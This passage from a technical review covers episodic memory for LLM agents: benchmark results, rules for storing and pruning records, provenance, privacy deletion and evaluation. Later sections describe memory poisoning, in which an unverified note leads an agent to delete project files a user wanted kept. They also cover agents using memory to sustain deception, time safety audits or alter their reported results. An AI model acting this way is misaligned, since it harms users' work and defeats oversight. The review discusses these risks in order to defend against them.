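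The researchers trained on some types of task and held out others. In ALFWorld, for example, the model learned to clean an object and put it away but was not trained on any task that involved heating one. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, had a similar split. These are the success rates for Ministral 3-8B.

| Method | ALFWorld, trained types (%) | ALFWorld, new types (%) | ScienceWorld, trained types (%) | ScienceWorld, new types (%) |
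|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with records, no training | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Training without records, none at test | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Training without records, records at test | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Training with records | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

After ordinary training, the model solved nearly all the familiar ALFWorld tasks but did worse on the new types than it did with prompting. Training with records preserved its success on familiar tasks and more than doubled its success on the new types. The other three models improved similarly on new ALFWorld tasks. Gemma 3-4B, for example, rose from 3.3% to 73.8% when training included records, but it stayed at about 6% on the new science tasks.

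The model had not been trained on the new task types, but its store held 1,805 expert trajectories of those types for ALFWorld, about 62% of them successful. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on the new types, in which they gave Ministral poorer stores and averaged the results over three runs.

| What the store held | ALFWorld, prompting (%) | ALFWorld, trained with records (%) | ScienceWorld, prompting (%) | ScienceWorld, trained with records (%) |
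|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories of the same types | 44.3 | 91.8 | 20.3 | 47.9 |
| Five such trajectories per type | 36.1 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Trajectories from a larger model | 44.3 | 90.2 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| Trajectories of other task types | 8.7 | 41.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| The agent's own first attempts | 0.0 | 60.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 30.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The agent did nearly as well with a sparse store as with a full one, and slightly better in ScienceWorld. Trajectories of the wrong type were much less useful. The agent's own first attempts in ALFWorld had all failed, but with those attempts in its prompt, the trained agent solved 60.7% of the same tasks on its second try, twice as many as with an empty store. The October study of lessons from failures also found that the lessons helped mainly with tasks the agent had already attempted.

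In ScienceWorld, the agent's own attempts were almost useless, and adding them to the expert store cut success from 47.9% to 29.7%. An agent's earlier attempt at the same task is likely to be the closest match, so failed attempts probably displaced expert trajectories from the prompt.

Training with records also made the model dependent on them. With an empty store it solved 3.1% of the new science tasks, while the model trained without records solved 14.6%. An agent trained this way therefore needs plenty of records for every kind of work it does. The gains may not carry over to the strongest current models, because the models tested were small and solved few of the tasks by themselves.

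### How many records to insert

Every inserted record takes up room in the prompt at every step of the task. Ferraz and colleagues measured the tokens, steps and time used on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, with the untrained Ministral model and records chosen once, at the start.

| Records | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per task | Total time (seconds) | ALFWorld success (%) | ScienceWorld success (%) |
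|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 2,770 | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 2,720 | 39.3 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 2,928 | 51.0 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 3,556 | 64.2 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 6,866 | 25.0 | 3,658 | 67.2 | 31.5 |

In ALFWorld, each added record helped, but by less each time. In ScienceWorld, adding more than two didn't help further. Total time was only a third longer with five records than with none, partly because the agent finished in fewer steps. The cost rises more steeply for a designer who pays per token. Multiplying tokens per step by the number of steps gives about 23,500 tokens per task with no records and 144,000 with four, or six times as many, before any discount for repeated text.

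That discount, and much of the speed, depends on keeping the same records in the prompt. The software can reuse its earlier computation if the start of the prompt doesn't change, but a new search at every step forces it to process the whole prompt again. Searching at every step sometimes improved the results, but with four records, it lowered success on the new ALFWorld task types from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest this may be because the agent's past actions stay in the prompt after the examples that prompted them are gone.

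The format of the records can matter more than their number. Qwen 2.5-7B solved 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks with four trajectories in JSON, but 1.5% with the same trajectories in plain text. With the same change, Ministral dropped from 64.2% to 48.5%, and Gemma hardly changed. A designer who finds that memory doesn't help should try another format before concluding that the records themselves are the problem.

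Shorter records are often enough. When Li and colleagues removed MATE's token limit, the average length rose from 1,617 to 7,861 tokens, but the 14B model still solved 81.3% of tasks. This suggests giving the billing agent brief versions of a few records, with their outcomes, and the full text of only the record whose assumptions have passed the check.

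## Which records to keep and which to delete

An agent that closely copies its records also copies their mistakes. If the program stores the result as a new record, the mistake is in memory twice, and a later search is more likely to find it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* by changing the rules for adding and deleting records while keeping the agents the same.

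### Four rules for adding a record

The experiments used three agents. Each record in an agent's memory held an input and the agent's output, and every retrieved record went into the prompt as an example to follow. The first agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, and retrieved four examples for each of 2,392 questions. The second planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and retrieved one example for each of 2,000 situations. The third classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack, and retrieved three examples for each. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

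Each agent began with 100 or 180 records and followed one of four rules:

- Fixed memory: the program adds nothing.
- Add everything: it stores every run.
- Lenient judge: a language model decides whether a run was good enough to store.
- Strict judge: the program compares the output with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a person who checks the work.

| Rule | Health records (%) | Records at the end | Driving (%) | Records at the end | Intrusion (%) | Records at the end |
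|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 | 100 | 40.5 | 180 | 60.3 | 100 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 2,411 | 32.5 | 2,125 | 60.0 | 1,300 |
| Lenient judge | 31.4 | 1,881 | 37.0 | 1,161 | 60.7 | 1,083 |
| Strict judge | 38.9 | 1,012 | 50.9 | 1,178 | 63.3 | 860 |

Adding everything to memory was worse than adding nothing, by 4 points on health records and 8 on driving. The strict judge did best on all three tasks, but it led by only 3 points on intrusion detection. With 1,200 samples, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the intrusion detection result is weak evidence by itself.

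The lenient judge for health records accepted a run if the agent had declared the task finished. The store sizes imply that it added about 1,780 runs, but only about 750 of the agent's answers were correct, so more than half of the new records were wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as with fixed memory, probably because the judge at least excluded runs that never reached an answer. For driving, the judge's instructions were to accept small movements in roughly the right direction, and the agent did worse than with fixed memory.

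Over time, success stayed flat or fell when the program added everything, but kept rising with the strict judge. Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same upward trend with the strict judge.

### How an error spreads through memory

They attribute these results to experience-following, the agent's tendency to produce an output similar to the one in a retrieved record when the new input closely resembles that record's input. They measured input and output similarity for every task. For the health-records task, input similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved questions, and output similarity was the score a plagiarism detector for program code gave to the old and new code. Both similarities rose as the store grew and closer matches became available.

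That correlation has other possible explanations. Similar questions need similar code whether or not the agent looks at its memory. The plotted values are also running averages over all tasks so far, and two averages can rise together just because the store is growing. For driving, the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the agent's path and the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents did much worse after their trajectories were replaced, which is better evidence that agents follow their records.

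This tendency can cause error propagation, in which the agent repeats an error from a record and the program stores the new run, then retrieves it for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect by running each driving agent again with the same retrieved examples, but with the path in each example replaced by the correct one. The gap in performance between the two versions shows how much the errors in memory hurt the agent. It appeared immediately under every rule that added records. It widened with the lenient judge and with no judge, but narrowed with the strict judge, whose agent overtook the error-free version after roughly 2,000 tasks. In a separate test, adding random noise to the starting records made the agent's performance drop within 500 tasks, even though the program stored nothing new.

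A small calculation shows why the adding rule has so much influence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent succeeds 80% of the time when the record it retrieves is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If m is the share of correct records in memory, then:

success rate = 0.8 × m + 0.2 × (1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6 × m

The agent's success rate is s = 0.2 + 0.6 × m, where m is the share of correct records in memory. The memory starts with only correct records, so m = 1 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. With a strict judge, m stays at 1. If the program stores everything, m drifts towards s, and both settle at 50%. If a lenient judge accepts every correct run and half of the wrong ones, m drifts towards s / (s + 0.5 × (1 − s)), and the success rate settles at about 69%.

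In this model, the strict judge only preserves the starting rate. In the driving experiment, however, the agent with the strict judge did 10 points better than the one with fixed memory, because a larger store is also more likely to contain a close match.

### Deleting by use and by usefulness

Deleting records keeps a store from growing forever, and Xiong and colleagues tested whether it also improves results. They compared three deletion rules, each combined with the strict or the lenient judge.

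Deletion by retrieval frequency removes records that the agent rarely retrieves. For the agent that answered questions about health records, the program checked every 200 tasks and deleted any record not retrieved in that time. For the other agents, it checked every 300 tasks and deleted records retrieved at most once. This limits the size of the store. The health-records agent retrieved four examples per question, or 800 in 200 questions, so at most 800 of the records checked can survive.

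Deletion by past usefulness removes records that tend to precede bad results. Once the program has retrieved a record at least five times, it averages the judge's scores for the tasks in which the record appeared and deletes the record if the average is below a threshold. For health records, the threshold was 0.7 with the strict judge and 0.3 with the lenient one.

Combined deletion applies both tests. The table shows success rates, with the number of records left at the end in brackets.

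| Judge | Deletion rule | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Intrusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Strict | Frequency | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Strict | Usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |
| Lenient | None | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
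| Lenient | Frequency | 30.3 (379) | 36.4 (426) | 59.6 (163) |
| Lenient | Usefulness | 32.0 (1,818) | 34.0 (1,019) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Lenient | Combined | 29.5 (377) | 35.6 (372) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting by frequency, which needs no judge, removed between 60% and 85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than 2 points, so most of the records in each store contributed little. With a strict judge, deleting by usefulness improved all three agents, and combined deletion gave the health-record agent its best result with a quarter of the records.

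With a lenient judge, deleting by usefulness lowered success by 3 points on driving and nearly 8 on intrusion detection. The judge mistakenly lets bad records in and later removes good ones.

The paper's formula for combined deletion multiplies the two tests, each of which is 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". The product is 1 only if both tests call for deletion, so this rule would delete fewer records than either test alone. But the combined rule left the smallest store in all six comparisons. For health records with the strict judge, it left 248 records, compared with 302 for frequency alone and 784 for usefulness alone. These sizes fit a rule that deletes a record when either test calls for deletion. The introduction also describes frequency as removing redundant records and usefulness as removing poor ones. The appendix states only that the combined rule reuses both sets of thresholds.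 A designer who wants the reported behaviour should therefore combine the tests with "or" instead of multiplying them.

### Records that resemble the task but don't help

Deleting by usefulness helped even though a strict judge had already kept out the wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to misaligned experience replay. Some records match a new input well, but the agent's output doesn't end up resembling theirs, so they take up room in the prompt without guiding the output. To show this, they took the record that each task had followed most closely and split the tasks by whether the program later deleted that record. Input similarity was about the same in both groups, but output similarity was much lower for the deleted records.

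The July 2026 version of the paper by Xiong, Lin and colleagues defines the problem more broadly, as runs that look correct but have limited or misleading value as examples. It also describes the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored records. Collecting these labels takes no extra work if the agent already gets a verdict on each task, as the billing agent does from its deployment pipeline.

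Like the utility scores that rank records for retrieval, these labels partly reflect how hard the tasks were. A threshold of 0.7 would delete the useful record from the earlier example, which averaged 0.63, and keep the idle one. The threshold for health records was also 0.7, though the agent succeeded on only about 40% of questions. The rule would therefore delete a record whose tasks went as well as the average task once it had been retrieved five times. The rule still raised the success rate, which suggests that the questions came in families of similar questions and that the agent did better without examples for the families it kept getting wrong.

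This mistake is more serious in deletion than in ranking, because a record ranked too low can still recover. The simplest protection is to move the record from the search index to an archive, which keeps it out of the prompt but lets a person restore it. A better threshold would compare each result with how well the agent usually does on that type of task.

To simulate a change in the agent's work, the researchers also sorted the health and driving tasks into three clusters and ran one cluster after another. The agents succeeded about as often as agents given the same tasks in mixed order. On health records, combined deletion did better than deletion by usefulness alone, presumably because deleting by frequency removes records of work that no longer comes up. In another test, the researchers limited the health-record agent to 100 records, the number it started with. After each task the program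 deleted records by frequency and, if more than 100 remained, removed the one with the lowest average. The agent still did much better than with its original 100 records, so the choice of records mattered more than their number.

### Storing only successes

The experiments by Sarukkai and colleagues seem to contradict these results. Their simplest method keeps adding records without a judge and never deletes any, yet it improved their agent on all three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), InterCode-SQL (database queries) and Wordcraft (a game of combining elements to make new ones). The agent used GPT-4o-mini and started with 4 to 18 human-written examples. The table shows success on new tasks, averaged over five runs.

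| Memory | ALFWorld (%) | InterCode-SQL (%) | Wordcraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plus every successful trajectory | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With whole databases curated | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| With single trajectories curated | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| With both | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Here "successful" means that the environment reported success at the end of the attempt, after checking the state of the simulated room or comparing the query's result with the correct one. Only successful attempts go into the database, so this filter is equivalent to the strict judge of Xiong and colleagues. The two papers' results therefore agree, and in both an agent improved when it stored runs filtered by their true outcome.

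The 16-point gain on ALFWorld was about as large as the gain from giving the agent two or three attempts at each task, and slightly larger than the gain from replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human examples alone. Most of the improvement came within the first quarter of the training tasks. On Wordcraft, an agent that began with an empty database never caught up with one that began with a few human examples, even after 4,000 tasks.

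Neither paper gives a reason to delete R2, the record of the failed restart, because both systems use retrieved records as examples to follow, not as warnings. Warnings need their own deletion rule because the agent will mostly retrieve them on tasks that are going badly, so averaging outcomes would give them low scores even when they help.

### Choosing among successes

Sarukkai and colleagues noticed that five runs of the same procedure produced databases of quite different quality. Chance affects which tasks an agent solves early, and the differences grow because those trajectories become examples for later tasks. The researchers tried two ways to exploit these differences.

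In database-level curation, five agents each build their own database from the same starting examples. After 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, the program compares their success rates since the last check and replaces the worst database with a copy of the best. This preserves combinations of trajectories that work well together. The early checks are based on very few tasks, and performance occasionally dipped when the databases were small.

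Record-level curation rates each trajectory by how the agent fared when it retrieved it:

quality = sum over tasks of (result × times retrieved) / sum over tasks of (times retrieved)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and "times retrieved" counts how often the agent retrieved that trajectory during the task. A trajectory retrieved for fewer than three tasks gets the average success rate over all tasks as a neutral score. For each training task, the program then keeps only the highest-quality successful trajectory from all five databases.

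Weighting by retrievals makes long failures count more than short successes. This agent searches at every step, and in ALFWorld a failed attempt can run to the limit of 30 steps, while a success often ends sooner. If the agent retrieves a trajectory at every step of two 10-step successes and one 30-step failure, the trajectory's quality is 20 / 50 = 0.40, although two of the three tasks succeeded.

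In other respects this method is safer than a fixed threshold. It compares trajectories that solve the same task, and the agent will tend to retrieve those for similar new tasks, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out. It also never removes the only example of a kind of task, because it keeps one trajectory for each solved task.

To test the score, the researchers also built databases from the lowest-rated successful trajectory for each task. These did worse than databases built from the highest-rated trajectories at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and at small sizes on InterCode-SQL. Success alone therefore doesn't make a trajectory a good example. Some of the successful trajectories contained bad decisions that happened not to prevent success.

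Both kinds of curation need five times as many model calls during training, though no more at test time. They also helped only in the long runs, which had up to 3,500 tasks. After 100 ALFWorld tasks, the agent scored 81% with both kinds and 84% when it simply stored every success. A company whose agent deploys software twice a week would need more than 30 years to reach 3,500 tasks, so it should store verified successes and leave curation until it has enough data.

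### Judging how a run succeeded

A designer can also judge the run itself instead of waiting to see what happens when the agent reuses it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, compute a trajectory quality loss, where lower is better:

loss = (1 − success) + (1 − process quality)

process quality = exp(−length penalty − share of invalid actions − loop penalty − early-error penalty)

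Each penalty lies between 0 and 1, and the program calculates it from the log without calling a model. The length penalty applies to runs longer than the average for the same task, and the loop penalty applies to repeated blocks of actions. The early-error penalty is 1 − (step of the first error / number of steps).

A successful 10-step run of ordinary length, with one invalid action at step 4 and no loops, has an invalid share of 0.1 and an early-error penalty of 0.6. Its process quality is therefore exp(−0.7) = 0.50, and its loss is 0.50. If the invalid action comes at step 10 instead, the early-error penalty disappears and the loss falls to about 0.10. Any success ranks above any failure, regardless of process quality, because successes always have a loss below 1 and failures a loss of at least 1.

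For each training task, the agent makes several attempts with retrieved records and several without, and the system moves the records' utility towards the difference in this loss between the two groups. This corrects the main flaw in averaging outcomes, which gives idle records credit on easy tasks even though the agent does equally well without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested different ways of ranking records in ALFWorld, using two 2026 models.

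| How the agent ranks records | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) | Qwen3.5-Flash, seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 84.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Similarity and utility from success or failure | 78.8 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 82.3 |
| Similarity and utility from trajectory quality | 91.4 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse with utility scores learned only from success or failure than with no utility scores. The researchers suggest that a stronger model succeeds so often that success or failure alone does little to distinguish good records from bad ones. If so, usefulness scores like those Xiong and colleagues used may lose value as models improve, although their experiment used the scores to delete records and this one used them to rank records. The gain in the last row is not all due to better ranking, because the system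 also used the quality loss to choose which trajectories to turn into lessons.

The method requires running each task both with and without memory, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live billing service. Its length penalty also favours short runs, so an agent that takes extra steps to check which jobs hold locks on the invoices table would score lower than one that guessed the right timeout.

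*Remember Me, Refine Me* (2026) combines similar ideas, adding only validated memories and pruning outdated ones by utility. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this memory outperformed a 14-billion-parameter one without any. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of having a memory at all.

### Records from other sources

Strict judging deals with honest mistakes but helps less with records that the agent did not write, or that contain text from someone else. A web page, an email or another agent's message can enter a record as an observation, and a model that later distils a lesson from the trajectory may present that text as something the agent learned.

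*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unverified note in memory describes routine cleanup as clearing the whole workspace. The note contributes to a lesson. In a later session, a user asks the agent to remove only temporary files, but the agent follows the lesson and deletes project files as well. Nothing in the request or that session looks wrong, because the bad advice came from the memory store.

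One system stores each lesson with the trajectory it came from, the actions and observations that support it, and a version number. When the agent retrieves a lesson, a trained model uses this history and the current task to estimate the risk that the lesson will cause harm or make the task fail. If the risk is high, a language model rewrites the lesson, the system stores the rewrite as a new version, and the trained model checks it again before the agent can read it. The second check is needed because a rewrite can keep the fault or add a new one.

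The training data for the risk model come from replays. The program restores the environment to a saved state and runs the task twice, once with the original lesson and once with a neutral version of the same text. The difference in outcome measures the lesson's effect. This method follows the same logic as the paired runs of Zhang and colleagues and, like them, requires an environment that a program can rewind.

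A simpler system can still record provenance. R1 already includes the source of its verdict. Each observation could also include its source, such as the deployment pipeline, the database or a web page, and the record could identify the agent that wrote it. The program could then block text from outside the company from reaching the agent as an instruction, or require a person's approval before distilling a lesson from it.

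Records by others can be harmful, but the human examples that Sarukkai and colleagues started with were useful, as were the expert trajectories that Ferraz and colleagues supplied. A designer may well want to add episodes the agent never experienced, as long as each one carries a label.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, considers the risks of giving agents episodic memory at all. An agent that remembers what it did and what it told people could sustain a complicated deception. It could retain things its user wanted it to forget and reveal them to an employer, a company or a government. It could also learn when safety audits usually happen, or reuse episodes in unexpected ways. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat and later enters the flat alone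 to get some, not understanding that the owner had asked permission.

The evidence for the deception risk was weak. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad for one task is a very crude form of episodic memory, and DeChant acknowledges that many of the risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems. Episodic memory can also make an agent safer, because a person can't watch everything it does, and a good record lets them find out what happened and why.

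DeChant proposes four principles to get the benefits with fewer of the risks. Each has a cost.

| Principle | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | they can monitor the agent and question it about the past | raw records are bulky and hard to search, and a summary may leave out what matters |
| Users can add and delete memories | privacy, trade secrets, control over what the agent will imitate | a user could also delete evidence of misuse |
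| Memories are separate from the rest of the system | a user can remove one cleanly | the agent may lose abilities that depend on closely integrated memories |
| The agent can't edit its memories | the record stays accurate, and the agent can't improve its reported results by changing it | the agent can't correct or merge its own records |

Text records in a database easily satisfy the separation principle, but fine-tuning a model on them breaks it by putting their content into the model's weights. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their best database and got slightly better results on two of the three benchmarks (96% against 93% on ALFWorld). However, DeChant points out that methods for removing information from weights are not yet reliable.

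The last principle conflicts with much of current practice. CoALA treats saving an experience as an action the agent may choose, and many systems let a model rewrite its lessons. DeChant's principle is closer to Soar's design, where the architecture stores episodes automatically and the agent can only read them. The deletion rules in this section can still comply if they are fixed and run by ordinary code that the model cannot call. Storing lessons separately from the original trajectory also keeps that record intact when a model rewrites a lesson.

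### Deleting a record completely

Suppose the log in R1 includes an invoice with a customer's name, and the customer asks the company to erase their data. Removing R1 from the search index would stop the agent from retrieving it, which is the right treatment for a record that is merely unhelpful. But the text would still exist, so this wouldn't satisfy the customer's request.

Even destroying R1 may leave its content elsewhere. Its embedding was computed from its text, a lesson may quote it, a later record such as R4 may repeat parts of it, and backups and raw event logs may contain the original. Ding and colleagues list deletion propagation among five rules that a persistent agent should always obey. Under this rule, deleting a record must extend to whatever the agent derived from it. They found that researchers had worked much more on accumulating and retrieving the state that agents keep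 than on governing, repairing or giving it up.

If every lesson and summary lists its source records, a program can follow these provenance links from R1, delete or rebuild everything derived from it, and report what it did. The same links help when a record is corrupted, in which case the company also wants to know which decisions the agent based on it. Without them, someone has to search the whole store for text that may have been paraphrased.

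Not storing the customer's name is easier still. The billing agent needs a record that a report locked the invoices table, but not of whose invoices were in it, so the program can strip names and account numbers before it writes the record. It has to do this before a model distils any lessons, and keep the details that made the fix work, such as the 5-second timeout.

The retail assistant's episodes about one customer should also never appear in a conversation with another. Filtering by customer identity before the similarity search prevents this. Such boundaries are harder to draw for agents that work across many services. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* argues that privacy frameworks designed for apps with separate data no longer fit well when memory persists across those apps.

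DeChant notes that monitoring and privacy also conflict. An auditor wants a complete history of the agent's actions, and the customer wants part of it deleted. One compromise is to erase the customer's details but keep an entry with the date of the deletion, the person who asked for it and the actions the agent took. The auditor can then see that the agent raised a timeout on a certain day and that the company later removed data from the record, but not whose invoice it was.

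## How to test whether the memory improves decisions

An auditor would test the billing agent's memory by asking what the agent did on a certain day and comparing the answer with the logs. A release manager would want to know whether fewer deployments fail with the memory than without it. The agent could pass the auditor's test and fail the manager's, because it might correctly report that it raised the lock timeout last week and still restart the service tomorrow. Researchers have mostly tested recall, which needs only a text and some questions with known answers.

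### Tests of recall

The questions in LoCoMo ask, for example, when something happened in a simulated conversation. REALTALK has similar questions about conversations between real people.

*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that recall tests can measure. Episodic recollection means recovering an event along with its time, place and participants. For example, the billing agent needs one of its records to answer "When did you last raise the lock timeout?" Episodic reasoning means working something out from several events, such as their order or number. To answer "How many deployments failed between that day and the restart?", the agent needs several records in the right order.

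The REMem system has a model turn each conversation into dated one-sentence summaries and short facts with start and end times. The model replaces words like "yesterday" with calendar dates and keeps facts that contradict each other. A program then links the summaries and facts in a graph. To answer a question, a model searches the graph by meaning or keyword, filters by date, follows links, and repeats until it has enough evidence.

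The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LoCoMo and REALTALK test recollection, while Complex-TR and Test of Time test reasoning about dated events. REMem has two versions, and each of its cells gives the better version's score.

| Method | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Embedding search (NV-Embed-v2) | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
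| HippoRAG 2, a graph memory | 74.0 | 55.8 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | not reported |
| REMem | 77.5 | 65.3 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

On recollection, REMem did better than the other memory systems but no better than a model given the full text of the conversation. Its 0.8-point lead on LoCoMo is well within the margin of error of about 2 points. On reasoning, it beat the model given the full text by 8 and 13 points. The Test of Time collections average only about 220 statements, which fit easily in a prompt, so the gain probably comes from filtering and sorting events by date.

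In all of these tests, the agent answers questions about other people's lives or lists of dated facts that it has read, not about anything it did. A high score shows that the agent can answer questions about a record, but it is little evidence that memory improves the agent's decisions.

### Tests of decisions

In a decision test, the agent does a series of tasks, keeps its memory from one task to the next, and is scored on how well it does them.

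*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,396 tasks that involve querying a database, running operating-system commands or searching a knowledge graph. The tasks in each environment share a set of basic skills, such as 22 for the database, so earlier tasks give practice for later ones. The agent's prompt contained its most recent successful trajectories, whether or not they resembled the new task. The success rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

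| Recent successes in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database (%) | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Operating system (%) | 43 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 44 |
| Knowledge graph (%) | 28 | 35 | 33 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

On the database tasks, four records gave nearly all of the benefit. On the operating-system tasks, 32 records did slightly worse than none. Splitting the records into groups and having the model vote across them helped. These scores date from May 2025, and a current model would start from a much higher baseline.

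*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned existing benchmarks into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and updated its memory. The table gives average success over four interactive environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 24 | 27 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions | 57 | 32 |
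| Recent records | 58 | 39 |
| Similar records | 63 | 46 |
| Similar records, revised by the agent as it works | 78 | 50 |

With Claude, recent records appear to add 34 points over the plain baseline but only one point over ReAct, though neither comparison agent has records of past tasks. The apparent benefit of memory therefore depends heavily on which memoryless agent is used for comparison. ReMem, the method in the last row, is unrelated to REMem.

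In both benchmarks, an agent could in principle solve each task without having seen the others. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has 701 tasks, each split into sessions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. In one task, an agent might buy a television in one session and a stand for it in a later one, where the instructions don't repeat the television's size. In others, it plans a group trip that new travellers join one at a time, or proves a series of lemmas that build on each other. Memory starts empty for each task and carries over between its sessions.

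No agent solved more than 20% of the tasks, averaged over five domains. He et al. contrast this with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, but the contrast depends partly on who measured the LoCoMo scores. Mem0, for example, solved 13% of their tasks and scored only 49.7% on LoCoMo when Shu et al. ran its open-source version. There is still a gap between recalling facts and using them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* cites systems that answer recall questions almost perfectly but score 40% to 60% when they have to use the same facts in a task such as web navigation.

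### Five controls

A higher score with memory has several possible explanations besides useful experience, and each control removes one.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No memory | the model could already do the tasks |
| A fixed set of human-written examples | any good examples would have helped, so the agent's own experience added nothing |
| Randomly chosen records | any record would have helped, so the search added nothing |
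| The same budget spent on extra attempts | the extra computation produced the gain |
| The whole history in a long context | selecting records was unnecessary |

Sarukkai and colleagues used the second control when they compared their growing database with the human examples it started from. Zhao and colleagues went further than the third control and found that strings of symbols sometimes helped as much as real lessons. The MemRL experiments used the fourth control, giving the agent ten tries without memory.

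The fourth control is easy to underestimate. Suppose memory raises success from 60% to 70% but doubles the cost of a task. An agent without memory could use the same budget to try twice. It would solve 84% of the tasks (1 − 0.4²) if the tries are independent and it can tell when it has succeeded. This comparison is less relevant to the billing agent, because each failed deployment does some harm and the company wants the first attempt to work.

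The main comparisons in the three benchmarks above include at most two of the five controls. Wei and colleagues come closest to including the third, because they tested recent records, which the program selected without regard to the task. In ALFWorld, Claude succeeded on 50% of tasks with only the history of the current task, 66% with recent records and 74% with records found by similarity search, so most of the gain did not depend on that search.

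A company can run a controlled test on a live service by switching memory off for a random half of its tasks, but the test may take a long time. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% by the usual statistical standards requires roughly 200 deployments in each half, which would take almost four years at two deployments a week. Replaying past deployments in a test environment is more practical, as long as the agent's memory contains nothing dated after the replayed deployment.

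### Whether a long context window is enough

Pink and colleagues argue against relying on better long-context models to give agents practically unlimited access to their past. They say a designer would have to know in advance how far back relevant information can lie. Over very long spans, the agent must then either process an enormous prompt or compress its history and risk losing details.

Evidence from 2026 supports the objection for short histories. He et al. gave the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, either its whole history or a separate memory.

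| Memory | All domains, success (%) | Web search, success (%) | Seconds per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 16 | 6 | 74 |
| Embedding search | 20 | 23 | 107 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 17 | 28 | 107 |
| Letta, a self-managed memory | 14 | 16 | 133 |
| Mem0 | 13 | 24 | 115 |
| ReasoningBank | 12 | 10 | 115 |

The agent with its whole history did better than all five systems that extract or reorganise memories, including two not shown here, and was the fastest. Only the systems that search stored text did better than it, and almost all of embedding search's lead came from the web search tasks, where each session adds a condition to the search and the record of one task averages over 120,000 tokens. In shopping, where records are about a third as long, the agent with its whole history completed 58% of the subtasks, compared with 55% for embedding search and 27% for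 ReasoningBank. The average gives the 20 physics problems as much weight as the 270 travel plans, so one more correct physics answer raises it by one point.

If each deployment leaves a log of 20,000 tokens, two deployments a week produce about 2 million tokens a year, which is as much as the largest context windows hold. After about six months, the billing agent would already be reading a million tokens at every step to find one timeout setting.

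The objection also applies only to the search over stored records, which long context can replace. An agent that puts its whole history in the prompt still has to store that history between sessions, and He and colleagues describe this as a memory whose retrieval function returns everything.

Fine-tuning is a weaker substitute for the memory store. Pink and colleagues point out that it needs a dataset, so a model can't learn from one event this way. A single failed deployment, for example, provides almost nothing to train on. They also note that fine-tuning doesn't preserve the details of particular events. They recommend periodically fine-tuning the model on what the agent has learned, as a complement to the store, and the training data would still come from the store.

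### Success per epoch and cumulative success

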